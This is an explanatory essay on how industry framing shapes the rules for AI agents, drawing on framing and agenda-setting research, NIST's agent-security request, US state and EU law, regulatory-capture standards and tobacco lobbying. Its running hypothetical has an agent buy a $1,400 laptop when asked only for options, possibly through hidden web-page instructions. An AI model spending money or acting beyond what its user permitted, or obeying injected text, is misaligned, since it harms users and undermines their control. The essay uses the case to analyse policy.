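# Industry framing and the regulation of AI agents: how influence is measured and what has been found

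## Frames, agendas and the rules for AI agents

Companies and trade associations use industry framing to shape regulation by influencing how officials and the public describe a problem. A company that wants no new law on artificial intelligence may describe AI as a race with China in which every rule is a handicap, while a company that wants one national law may describe the laws of fifty states as red tape. Safety researchers, consumer groups, unions and elected officials also choose descriptions that favour the rules they want. Political scientists have studied such contests for decades in fields including tobacco, nuclear power and crime.

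A recent contest of this kind concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions in software or in the world with limited human direction. For example, an assistant that books a flight is an agent in this sense, but one that only suggests a flight is not. Governments are working out what rules agents need, while the companies that build agents explain to them what kind of problem an agent is. It is hard to tell whether these explanations have changed the rules, partly because people who argue about it mean different things by "frame", and partly because the rules are spread across many places and few of them mention agents.

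### What a frame is

Studies of framing usually start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which draws on scattered work across the social sciences. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs, which treated a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. One sentence can perform several of these functions, many sentences perform none, and a frame need not perform all four.

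What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent of people chose the certain option. Only 22 percent chose it when the same options were described by the number of deaths (400 people will die, or a one-third chance that nobody will).

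That result can't be applied directly to lawmaking, because the subjects read one description of an invented disease, while a legislator's aide reads several competing descriptions of a real problem, often each promoted by a lobbyist. Entman also cautions that people bring their own beliefs to a text, so finding a frame in it does not show that the frame influenced anyone.

Suppose someone asks an agent to look for a cheap replacement for a broken laptop, wanting only a list of options. The agent instead buys one for $1,400 with the card stored in the browser. Here is that event in three frames.

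| | Consumer protection | Security | Competitiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | A customer lost money to a product that spent without consent | Agents that hold payment cards are open to hijacking | One mistake may frighten lawmakers into rules that slow American firms |
| Cause | The company shipped the agent without a confirmation step | Hidden instructions on a web page, and loose access controls | Conflicting state laws and a lack of common standards |
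| Moral judgement | A company should answer for what it sells | The attacker is guilty, and a careless developer shares the blame | Overreaction would hand the lead to China |
| Remedy | Mandatory approval before payment, and a right to a refund | Technical standards for permissions, authentication and testing | Voluntary guidance, and a federal law that overrides state laws |

The remedies come from different institutions. A state attorney general can pursue the refund, a standards body can write the technical standard, and only Congress can pass the overriding law. Each frame also has gaps. The security frame has little to offer the person with the unwanted laptop if no attacker was involved, and the competitiveness frame leaves that person out altogether.

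All three frames can be accurate at once. An agent can lack a confirmation step and be open to hijacking in a country with conflicting state laws. Facts still limit which frames fit a given incident, since the agent's activity log may show whether a web page contained hidden instructions. The industry also doesn't share a single frame. A firm that sells security software gains from the security frame, and a large developer with a big legal department may prefer one strict national rule to many mild local ones.

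A frame can also become fixed in a name. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's point that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood. The Trump administration has twice renamed the US government's AI testing body, which began as the AI Safety Institute. It first became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, expects Congress to ask questions about this history. Both new names drop "safety" and add "innovation", which is evidence that the frame changed inside the government but doesn't show who wanted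 the change.

### How an issue gets attention

A frame does little for the group promoting it unless people with power are paying attention to the issue. Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, and some aspects of them, gain public and official attention. Three bodies of research on agenda-setting lead to different expectations about what an industry will do.

For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked the voters, none of whom was firmly committed to a candidate, what the government should concentrate on. Over the same weeks they coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that supplied nearly all the town's campaign news. The issues with the most prominent coverage were also the ones voters named most,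 with a correlation of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. For less prominent items the correlation was 0.979. To test whether voters had noticed only the news about their own side, McCombs and Shaw compared the priorities of voters who leaned towards a candidate first with all the news and then with news about their own party. All the news was the better match in 18 of 24 comparisons.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The study's tables list only five main issues, and a near-perfect match across five items is much easier to get than one across fifty. The figures also compare a town's voters as a group with the press as a group, so they cannot show that any individual reader changed priorities after reading the coverage. Editors may have been following the voters. McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that the correlations did not prove the effect.

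Their claim covers which issues people think about, but not what they conclude. Applied to industry, it suggests that companies will compete for coverage when they want a law and prefer no coverage when they don't. A trade group that wants Congress to override state AI laws needs reporters to write about the burden of complying with all of them. A company that is happy with no rule on agent purchases benefits most if the laptop story is never published.

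Attention alone rarely produces a law. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains how the political scientist John Kingdon, in his 1984 study of US federal policymaking, separated three streams that each move at their own pace: problems, policies and politics. Problems come and go quickly, sometimes after a dramatic event. Policies take far longer, because congressional staff, academics and interest groups pass proposals around and soften them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. Politics gives policymakers the motive and opportunity to act, often through an election. Major change needs all three streams to meet in a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them.

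Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, which changed the politics stream in Kingdon's model. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January. If this opens a window for rules on agents, those who already have a draft will have the advantage, because, as Kingdon writes, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

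Companies can therefore be expected to write model bills and draft standards before any incident, then attach them to whatever problem arises. This can be checked with dates. If a trade group proposed overriding state laws in the name of innovation one year and child safety the next, it chose the remedy first and used the problem to promote it. Consumer and safety groups also prepare drafts in advance, so the pattern is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The larger difficulty is that researchers can easily stretch the scheme to fit different cases. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 applications between 2000 and 2014 and observe that few stay faithful to Kingdon's original concepts. The idea of a policy window also explains very little if researchers can recognise one only after a law has passed.

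Frank Baumgartner, Bryan Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, use two ideas to explain why American policy stays the same for years and then changes suddenly. A policy image is the mixture of fact and emotion through which people understand an issue. A venue is an institution with the authority to decide the issue, such as an agency, a congressional committee, a court or a state legislature. When one venue controls an issue and one favourable image supports that control, the result is a policy monopoly, and policy changes slowly. Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents associated nuclear power with danger and environmental damage, because a new image gives new institutions a reason to step in.

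This suggests that an industry that likes its current venue would call the issue technical and best left to experts. Groups shut out of that venue would talk about danger, children or jobs to interest legislators and prosecutors. An industry may also seek a new venue itself. When state legislatures turn hostile, companies can ask Congress for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

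Baumgartner and colleagues are cautious about single-cause explanations. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings had all risen together. The researchers could not say which of the three was the primary cause. The same problem arises when someone credits a statute to one company's talking point.

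Loud industry campaigns fit McCombs and Shaw's theory, and quiet technical ones fit Baumgartner and Jones's. An analyst who counts both publicity and its absence as signs of influence will find it in every case, so the analyst must write down the expected pattern before looking at the evidence.

### Why an agent is not a chatbot with a credit card

The most useful official definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the US Commerce Department that houses the testing centre. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. The request covers only systems that can cause persistent changes outside themselves. It excludes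 chatbots and systems that look up documents to answer a question, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously.

If a chatbot recommends a bad laptop, a person still has to decide whether to buy it, whereas an agent can place the order and spend the money itself.

It can be unclear what a user has permitted an agent to do. "Find me a cheap laptop" could be read as permission to buy one, and people who give instructions in ordinary language seldom state the limits. The shop cannot see the instruction. NIST asked about controls that bear on an agent's authority, including human approval for consequential actions and restrictions on the tools and data an agent can reach.

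Identifying who acted is a related problem. If an agent logs in with its user's password, the shop's records show only the user. A bank checking the payment would need a way to tell the customer from the customer's agent, and both from an agent controlled by an attacker. NIST's questions cover how agents interact with authentication systems, other agents, and people who never chose to use an agent, such as the clerk who handles a return.

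Agents make liability harder to assign because more parties are involved. The bill for the laptop could fall on the user, the developer of the model, the firm that built the agent around the model, the shop or an attacker. NIST did not ask in its notice who should pay, which makes sense for an agency that writes technical guidance and has no say over damages. But the omission also shows how a venue narrows an issue, since a commenter who thought liability was the central question had to raise it unprompted.

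NIST notes that operators can deploy agents with little or no human supervision, and it asked to what extent anyone uses methods for undoing unwanted actions. Having to approve every click would leave a user with no benefit from the agent, but an agent that needs no approval may buy something the user didn't want, such as a laptop. Most practical proposals concern how much approval to require between these extremes, and any such rule will cost some companies more than others.

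### Which rules apply in December 2026

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union regulate models, uses or the conduct of sellers. These laws cover agents indirectly, so whether and how they apply to a particular agent depends on what it does and which model it runs on.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Addicting Info's October 2026 survey *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms. General federal law still applies to companies that sell or run agents.

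Most of the binding law written for AI is therefore state law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws place duties on the developers of these models, so a small firm that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model would probably have few duties under them, even when its agent misbehaves.

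Several other state laws have their own dates, which the compliance site AI Law Tracker listed in July 2026:

- Illinois's law on AI in employment took effect on January 1, 2026. It would matter for an agent that screens job applicants.
- California's AI Transparency Act had a date of August 2, 2026.
- New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.
- The Colorado AI Act has the same date, but Addicting Info reports a court fight over Colorado's law, so its status is unsettled.

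Six months after President Trump warned states against regulating AI, they were increasingly doing so anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

In the United States, the binding rule that best fits the case of the unwanted laptop is probably an old one. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are applying existing consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws to AI. A company that advertised an agent that asks before it pays, but shipped one that doesn't, would have trouble under ordinary consumer law even without an AI statute. An industry can therefore defeat every AI bill in a state and still face enforcement there, so a count of failed bills overstates how much regulation it has avoided.

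The European Union's central AI law is the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives companies 16 more months to comply with the rules for high-risk uses. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) puts the new deadline for the Act's eight listed categories of high-risk use at December 2, 2027, with a further deadline in August 2028. The duties for those eight categories, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, have not changed.

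The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2, 2026, as originally scheduled. The high-risk rules will apply to an agent that sorts job applications from December 2027, while a shopping agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories and is mainly subject to the disclosure duty.

The amendment is also a first example of a frame that does not quite match the outcome. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around it was of "simplification", "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates and wanted deeper cuts, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and sees extra time as the main gain. The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the measures as help for companies that keeps the law's main provisions, and also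 announces a new ban on "nudifier" apps. The Council, which represents the member governments, gave final approval on June 29 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The competitiveness frame was widespread, but the final text contained a delay, largely unchanged duties and one extra prohibition, a smaller retreat than someone who had coded only the speeches would have predicted.

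Most US federal work on AI agents is voluntary guidance. On its *Super intelligence* page, last changed on September 30, 2026, NIST describes its role as research, testing, guidelines and standards. Its existing documents include a general framework for managing AI risk, a companion to that framework for generative AI, and a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems. Private developers are not legally required to follow any of them. CAISSI's position is unsettled. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House.

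The distinction between binding rules and voluntary commitments is not absolute, because a voluntary commitment can later become evidence against the company that made it. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check that they agree with what the companies tell Congress, regulators and attorneys general.

### Requests for information and rulemaking

A docket is the public file of a government proceeding, including the comments people send in. US agencies open dockets for different purposes, and the purpose determines what a comment can change.

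In notice-and-comment rulemaking, a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and must consider them before it issues a final rule, which binds the people it covers. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) traces this procedure to the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules.

A request for information (RFI) comes before a proposed rule or takes the place of one. The agency publishes questions instead of a draft. Both RFIs and proposed rules appear in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal) and collect comments on regulations.gov, but an RFI need not lead to a binding rule. In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST said that input on agent security would inform "voluntary guidelines and best practices".

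Most federal AI dockets appear to be of this kind. Tran and colleagues assembled 40 AI dockets from 10 agencies and kept only those that had led to a government response. Their examples of responses are guidance documents, white papers and reports.

Influence is harder to trace through a request for information (RFI) than through a proposed rule. Researchers can compare a proposed rule with the final rule to see what changed after the comments came in, but an RFI has no draft text to compare. When a guideline later matches a company's comment, the agency may have taken the idea from the company, or both may have taken it from common practice. NIST's notice on agents already mentioned "least privilege", the principle of giving software only the access it needs, so finding that principle in the guidance would not show that commenters who recommended it had influenced NIST. Yet framing has the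 most scope to influence an agency at the RFI stage, because the agency is still asking what the problem is.

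## Stating a claim of influence that evidence can test

The claim that industry framing shaped the rules for AI agents is too vague for evidence to disprove. Companies describe agents in so many ways that an official's description will nearly always match one of them, and almost any rule suits somebody in the industry. To make the claim testable, an analyst has to name the actor, the frame, the decision and the date, and say what would have happened without the frame's influence.

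Suppose several AI agents buy laptops their users did not want, and in March a state agency proposes that an agent must get its user's approval before every payment. The final rule, issued in September, requires approval only for payments above $500. An analyst claims that a trade group won the exemption for smaller payments between March and September by describing approval as red tape for small shops, and that the agency would otherwise have kept its March proposal.

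This claim could turn out to be false. A February memo might show that staff always planned to settle at $500, or the trade group's letters might never mention red tape.

Nobody can observe what the agency would have done without the trade group, so the analyst needs a stand-in, such as the March proposal or a neighbouring state where the group did not campaign. Both are imperfect because agencies sometimes propose more than they expect to keep, and trade groups may stay out of states where they expect to lose.

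Showing that the frame mattered takes further evidence, because a trade group can also win by donating to campaigns or threatening to move jobs elsewhere. The case that framing mattered is stronger if the agency's explanation of the final rule repeats the group's account of the problem, including details that no other commenter used.

### Attention, definition, text and enforcement

Framing can affect whether officials pay attention to an issue, how they officially define the problem, what they write into the rule, and how they enforce it. An industry can influence one of these outcomes but not the next.

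Hearings, dockets and news coverage are evidence of attention. The official definition of the problem is in the notices and speeches where an agency explains what is wrong. If those documents treat the laptop purchase as a hijacking risk and never as a refund problem, the agency has adopted the security frame in its definition. Comparing drafts shows changes in the text. Investigations, fines and staffing are evidence of enforcement, which matters because an approval rule does not help the buyer if nobody checks compliance.

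In the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the competitiveness frame dominated the official language, but most of the duties in the text survived. Enforcement can also come before any agreed text. Dayen (2023), a journalist at The American Prospect, reports that US trade officials questioned Vietnam about proposed laws affecting digital trade and put a retaliatory tariff on France over its digital services tax. The United States had no digital trade agreement with either country, so an analyst who looked only for treaty text would have missed both actions.

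### When no rule is made

Many companies would prefer no rule on agents at all, and a missing rule has no text to examine. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss describe "corrosive capture", in which firms make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. Their possible examples include regulators who fail to use their powers, and two federal banking agencies that overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. They think capture is less likely when elected legislators weaken the rules, because voters have a say. By that reasoning, an act of Congress overriding state AI laws would be harder to call capture than an agency's quiet decision not to regulate agents.

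The absence of a rule also needs little explanation, because federal AI bills normally fail. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites a tracker that listed more than 150 of them in the 118th Congress alone. The United States still has no comprehensive AI statute. Carpenter and Moss point out that policy can stay the same because of inertia, broad public support, or institutions such as the filibuster and the presidential veto.

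To test a claim that industry blocked a rule, researchers need to identify a point when the rule could have passed, such as a committee vote, a veto, a missed deadline or a withdrawn draft. They also need a comparison, such as similar bills that the industry ignored. If those bills failed at the same rate as the ones it opposed, the industry's campaign probably made little difference.

Evidence of influence usually shows how much effort lobbyists made, not whether they changed the outcome. California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, is an example. SOMO's *The United States*, a campaign group's account of technology lobbying, describes how opponents in 2025 converged on the message that the bill would stifle innovation and ban useful technologies. A witness quoted by SOMO counted about a hundred people lobbying in the Capitol during the last days of the session, half of them there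 to kill this bill. The same witness says the bill banned nothing and only required developers to test for discrimination and users of the tools to disclose them, which anyone can check against the bill's text. But the headcount does not show that any legislator changed position. To show influence, an analyst would need to find legislators who had supported the bill, dropped it after meeting its opponents, and gave the supposed ban as their reason.

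### Why officials and industry might agree

When an official document matches an industry's wording, influence is only one explanation. The officials may have already agreed with the industry. Something else, such as an election, may have changed both sides' positions. Or the industry may have had a good argument.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry influence | Officials change position after contact with the industry and adopt reasons peculiar to it | Officials held the same position before the contact |
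| Prior agreement | Earlier votes, speeches or drafts take the same line | Officials reversed themselves soon after the lobbying |
| A shared cause | The change arrives with new appointees and extends to areas where the industry did not lobby | The same officials change course while the politics stay the same |
| A sound argument | Officials check the evidence, and people with no stake reach the same conclusion | Officials repeat an error that critics had already corrected |

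Researchers have mistaken broad agreement for influence before. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later scholars blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. In the book's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study, which Moss co-wrote, found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group supported the refusal. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the book, Wallach adds that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and broadcasters were split, with some of them the strongest supporters of expansion.

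Proof of misconduct isn't enough to show that industry shaped a policy either. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, some staff at the US agency in charge of offshore drilling took bribes and excessive gifts from companies they regulated. The agency also favoured production, opening 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico to development. But the political scientist Christopher Carrigan, whose chapter both Wallach and the editors discuss, found that voters and elected legislators had pushed for production too, so the bribes and gifts may not explain the agency's policy.

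Both industry influence and elections have shaped mine safety regulation. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees had a measurable effect on the mine safety agency's actions, beyond the industry's influence. Wallach describes regulators as sometimes favouring the industry, especially under Republican administrations, because voters elected a government friendly to business. These causes can overlap, since an industry may have helped pay for the winning campaign. Analysts of AI agent rules will face the same difficulty if the Congress elected in November 2026 passes a national standard that some large developers had asked for, because the developers and the election will both be plausible causes.

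A sound argument is the hardest explanation to separate from influence, because persuading someone is a way of influencing them. If a company won with a good argument, that confirms a claim that its framing changed the rule, but it is a serious objection to a claim that its influence was undue. Dickinson, a law professor, argues that contract, tort and fraud law can already handle AI and that new statutes tend to protect big incumbents, a position many companies would like. A legislator could oppose a bill on agents after reading Dickinson, without having met a lobbyist. Wallach argues that business winning arguments legitimately and business capturing a regulator can look identical in the data, which is a problem for studies of whether agencies change rules after comments.

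### Carpenter's standard for capture

People often move from "industry influenced this" to "industry captured the regulator", which is a much bigger claim. Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

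- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry acted, intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

A match between a rule and an industry's wishes does none of these. The rule might also serve the public, or the industry might have done nothing to bring it about. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013), a chapter of the same book, notes that several generations of research found such correlations, but few studies ruled out alternatives such as ordinary representation or a coincidence of public and private interests. Tran and colleagues give the same warning about AI rules. Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll, who said that all regulation redistributes income, so a search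 for winners is almost certain to find some.

Evidence of motive does not establish influence either. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission it had created would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected. A leaked strategy memo from an AI company would likewise be good evidence of what the company intended but almost no evidence that it succeeded.

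The public interest is the most difficult part of the claim to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that analysts use the purpose of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works adequately for an agent that spends money without consent, because consumer protection law already exists and an analyst can check whether officials applied it. It's less useful for voluntary federal guidance on agents, because Congress has passed no general AI statute whose purpose the guidance could contradict.

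Capture also comes in degrees. In the simplest version of Moss and Carpenter's distinction, capture is weak if a regulation's benefits still exceed its costs plus the loss that capture causes, and strong if they fall short. With invented figures of 100 for benefits and 60 for costs, a loss of 25 leaves the public 15 better off than with no regulation, while a loss of 50 leaves it 10 worse off. Capture is a reason to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely only in the second case.

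Wallach finds the standard exceptionally demanding, with some justification. Carpenter and Moss say the closest thing to a proven case is airline regulation by the old Civil Aeronautics Board, and they concede that even there, industry action and intent are hard to prove. They admit that a standard almost nothing meets will miss some real capture, but they accept this because they think people currently diagnose capture far too often. Wallach also complains that some of the book's own contributors apply the idea much more loosely, and that people can use accusations of capture to dismiss opponents without arguing about the policy.

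Claims about AI agents should separate influence on a rule from harm to the public. An analyst who has good evidence that a company's framing changed a sentence in a rule should be able to report that without also proving that the change harmed the public. The same standard applies to a company that accuses its rivals of seeking strict rules to shut out start-ups.

### Influence that leaves few traces

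The political theorist Steven Lukes argues that the most effective power may prevent disagreement from arising, by shaping what people want or think possible. If no legislator has imagined that an agent's developer could owe the buyer a refund, nobody will propose such a rule, no lobbyist will need to oppose it, and an analyst who looks for a change of position will find none.

The sociologist Wendy Li calls this the third face of power, and explains the three faces by comparing politics to sport. The first face shows in who wins the game and the second in the referee. The third is the field, the rulebook and the shared belief that there is a game to play. Li's *Technology, Regulation, and Capture* describes how lobbyists extended ideas that trade officials already held into new frames, which the officials then built into research and law, resulting in capture behind a "veneer of consensus".

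According to Dayen, Li interviewed 33 trade professionals, obtained emails between officials and lobbyists through freedom of information requests, and did six months of fieldwork in Washington. The study also had a baseline for measuring change, because US trade negotiators had earlier followed copyright owners, who wanted technology platforms held responsible for what users posted. At a public event in 2013, a trade official was still ambivalent about how to treat data, while lobbyists on the same panel insisted that any barrier to data was like a tariff. The official eventually came to agree with the lobbyists, and later joined a technology trade association. Li found many emails and public remarks in which lobbyists introduced talking points that officials later repeated.

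The government's research also changed. The US International Trade Commission, which supplies negotiators with analysis, relied heavily on technology companies' figures and raised its estimate of how much digital trade would add to growth. Industry groups then promoted that estimate to the negotiators.

This is good evidence that officials changed their minds and that companies worked to change them. It is weaker evidence that the companies caused the whole change, because lobbyists who explain their methods to a researcher have some reason to exaggerate their success. It is also disputed whether the public lost. When Dayen's magazine asked the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, about similar digital trade terms in a later agreement, he said the standards matched the administration's values. Officials also proved able to imagine an alternative and reverse the consensus. University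 of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research from Wendy Li Featured in New York Times Op-Ed* (2023) reports that the US trade representative withdrew support for a World Trade Organization proposal of this kind in late 2023.

Lukes's argument becomes untestable if an analyst counts open conflict as evidence of visible influence and silence as evidence of hidden influence. Carpenter and Moss avoid this problem by holding influence on a regulator's assumptions to the same standard as any other kind of capture. Such influence, which James Kwak calls "cultural capture" in a chapter of their book, qualifies only if firms deliberately set out to change prevailing opinion for their own benefit and the public was worse off as a result. Li's study comes closer than most to meeting this standard because officials' earlier views were on record. For AI agents, the equivalent would be what officials wrote about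 agents before they began meeting the companies that sell them.

### Counting the demands a group wins

Preference attainment is the share of a group's stated demands that the final decision meets. Researchers can calculate it from public documents, but it is easy to misread.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a trade group makes 10 demands about a rule on agents and the final rule meets 7 of them. Its raw score is 70%. But the agency's first draft, written before the group commented, already met 5. Only the other 5 were still open to influence, and the group gained 2 of those, or 40%. If the draft's concessions all survive, the calculation is

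gain = (demands met in final rule − demands met in draft) ÷ (all demands − demands met in draft).

In the same example, an invented consumer group made 8 demands. The draft met 2 of them and the final rule met 5. The group's raw score is 63%, lower than the trade group's, but it gained 3 of the 6 demands the draft had not met, or 50%. A reporter who compared raw scores would wrongly name the trade group as the winner.

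Starting from the draft reflects the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck. As Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck*, luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability. For example, if Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

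Even the 40% is an upper limit on the trade group's success in getting new demands met after the draft came out, because other commenters may have asked for the same two changes, or the agency may have made them for its own reasons. The figure also depends on how the group writes its list. If it adds 5 demands that the draft already meets, its raw score rises to 80% and its gain stays at 40%. If it instead adds 5 hopeless ones, the gain falls to 20%. Every demand counts the same, whether it concerns a definition that exempts half the industry or the date of a report. The score also doesn't count work to defend the 5 points already in the draft, which might have been the group's most important work if consumer groups had tried to remove them.

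Lukes and Haglund raise the more basic objection that when outcomes repeatedly match a group's interests, chance alone is not a plausible explanation, because past uses of power may have produced the favourable starting point. In the trade example, companies were telling negotiators about their interests before any treaty text existed. An analyst who counts only changes from the first draft would miss the effect of those meetings on the draft itself. The remedy is an earlier baseline, such as officials' notes or speeches from before the meetings, if any survive. A request for information has no draft, so the agency's opening questions have to serve as one.

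### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Some of the best-known evidence on AI lobbying is expert opinion. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy, among them a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers. Most were in the United States. The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

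- agenda-setting, such as telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, including private meetings and dinners (13)
- influence through academia, for example by funding research (10)
- information management, such as withholding details about a model or publicising only its good uses (9)
- the status of technical experts and chief executives (7)
- influence through the media (7)

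The counts show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much any channel changed a law. Fifteen people can share an impression because they have all seen such influence firsthand or because they have read the same articles, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and Wei and colleagues approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews also predate most of the AI rules now in force. Birhane, Angius and colleagues have since drawn up a taxonomy of capture mechanisms, but it doesn't measure their effects either.

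The interviews are more useful for deciding where to look for influence. One European think-tank executive said the period before anyone drafts a law may matter most. Preference attainment is least able to detect influence in that period. Most interviewees who discussed the content of policy worried about rules that were too weak or never written, and only three interviews covered the use of regulation to hold back competitors. Enforcement came up less, though one interviewee recalled that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements while enforcement officials did not understand what was happening.

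Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many were concerned about industry's influence. They also differed on what the policy should achieve, and together named 14 goals in the public interest. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and no other goal came up in more than seven, so even this small group of specialists would have struggled to agree on the account of the public interest that Carpenter's standard requires.

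## What tobacco, oil and food companies did, and what it achieved

Li could measure how far trade officials' views had moved because their earlier views were on record. Researchers have few such records for AI companies but many for older industries. Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal files public, journalists and Exxon itself released some of the oil company's, and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes what food companies write to it. These records show which arguments companies used against regulation and suggest what to look for with AI agents. They contain much less proof that the arguments changed any rules.

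### Tobacco's internal files

Someone leaked a few thousand tobacco industry documents to a researcher in 1994, and the industry's 1998 settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states released millions more. Smith and McDaniel (2016) recount this in a commentary on *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016), a study of how the industry fights regulation. By 2016, the archive of these documents held more than 14 million, and researchers had published over 800 papers based on it.

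Ulucanlar and colleagues analysed 65 papers on the tobacco industry's political activity, 45 about taxes and 20 about marketing rules. They labelled each idea in the papers as an argument or an action, then grouped the labels into strategies. The companies argued that a proposed policy would fail to improve health and would hurt shopkeepers, taxpayers, smokers and the poor. The researchers called their model the "policy dystopia model" after this forecast of disaster. The companies played down their own losses, and when they did mention them, presented them as losses to the whole economy.

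The table lists six of the arguments and the number of papers that reported each. The last column gives an invented version of each argument, applied to a rule that AI agents must get approval before every payment.

| Tobacco argument | Papers | Invented equivalent for AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government is unreasonable or unaccountable | 21 | Officials who have never built an agent wrote this rule |
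| The policy will increase smuggling | 14 | Users will switch to foreign agents that never ask |
| It creates a nanny state | 11 | Adults can decide for themselves how their agents spend |
| It will cost sales and jobs | 10 | Small shops will lose orders while agents wait for approval |
| It will backfire | 9 | People will approve every request without reading it |
| The evidence is too weak | 6 | Nobody has shown that unwanted purchases are common |

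Disputing the science is probably the industry's best-known tactic, yet it appears in far fewer of the papers than complaints about unreasonable government. This may be partly because some of the papers cover taxes, and opponents of a tax have less need to argue about whether smoking causes cancer. The counts also depend on what researchers chose to report, so they are a poor guide to how often companies used each argument.

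Some of the invented arguments could be true. For example, people do click through requests without reading them. An analyst who finds such an argument in a company's letter knows what type it is but still has to check whether it is right.

Internal files also provide evidence of what companies thought of their own arguments. A British American Tobacco document recommended lobbying governments with arguments from trade law even though these were "sometimes not conclusive in themselves". According to a 1989 Philip Morris paper, the company would need to "talk in a variety of voices", including those of independent scientists and smokers. R.J. Reynolds created both a group to campaign against smuggling and a company that maintained its smuggling networks in Canada. The industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax rise reversed.

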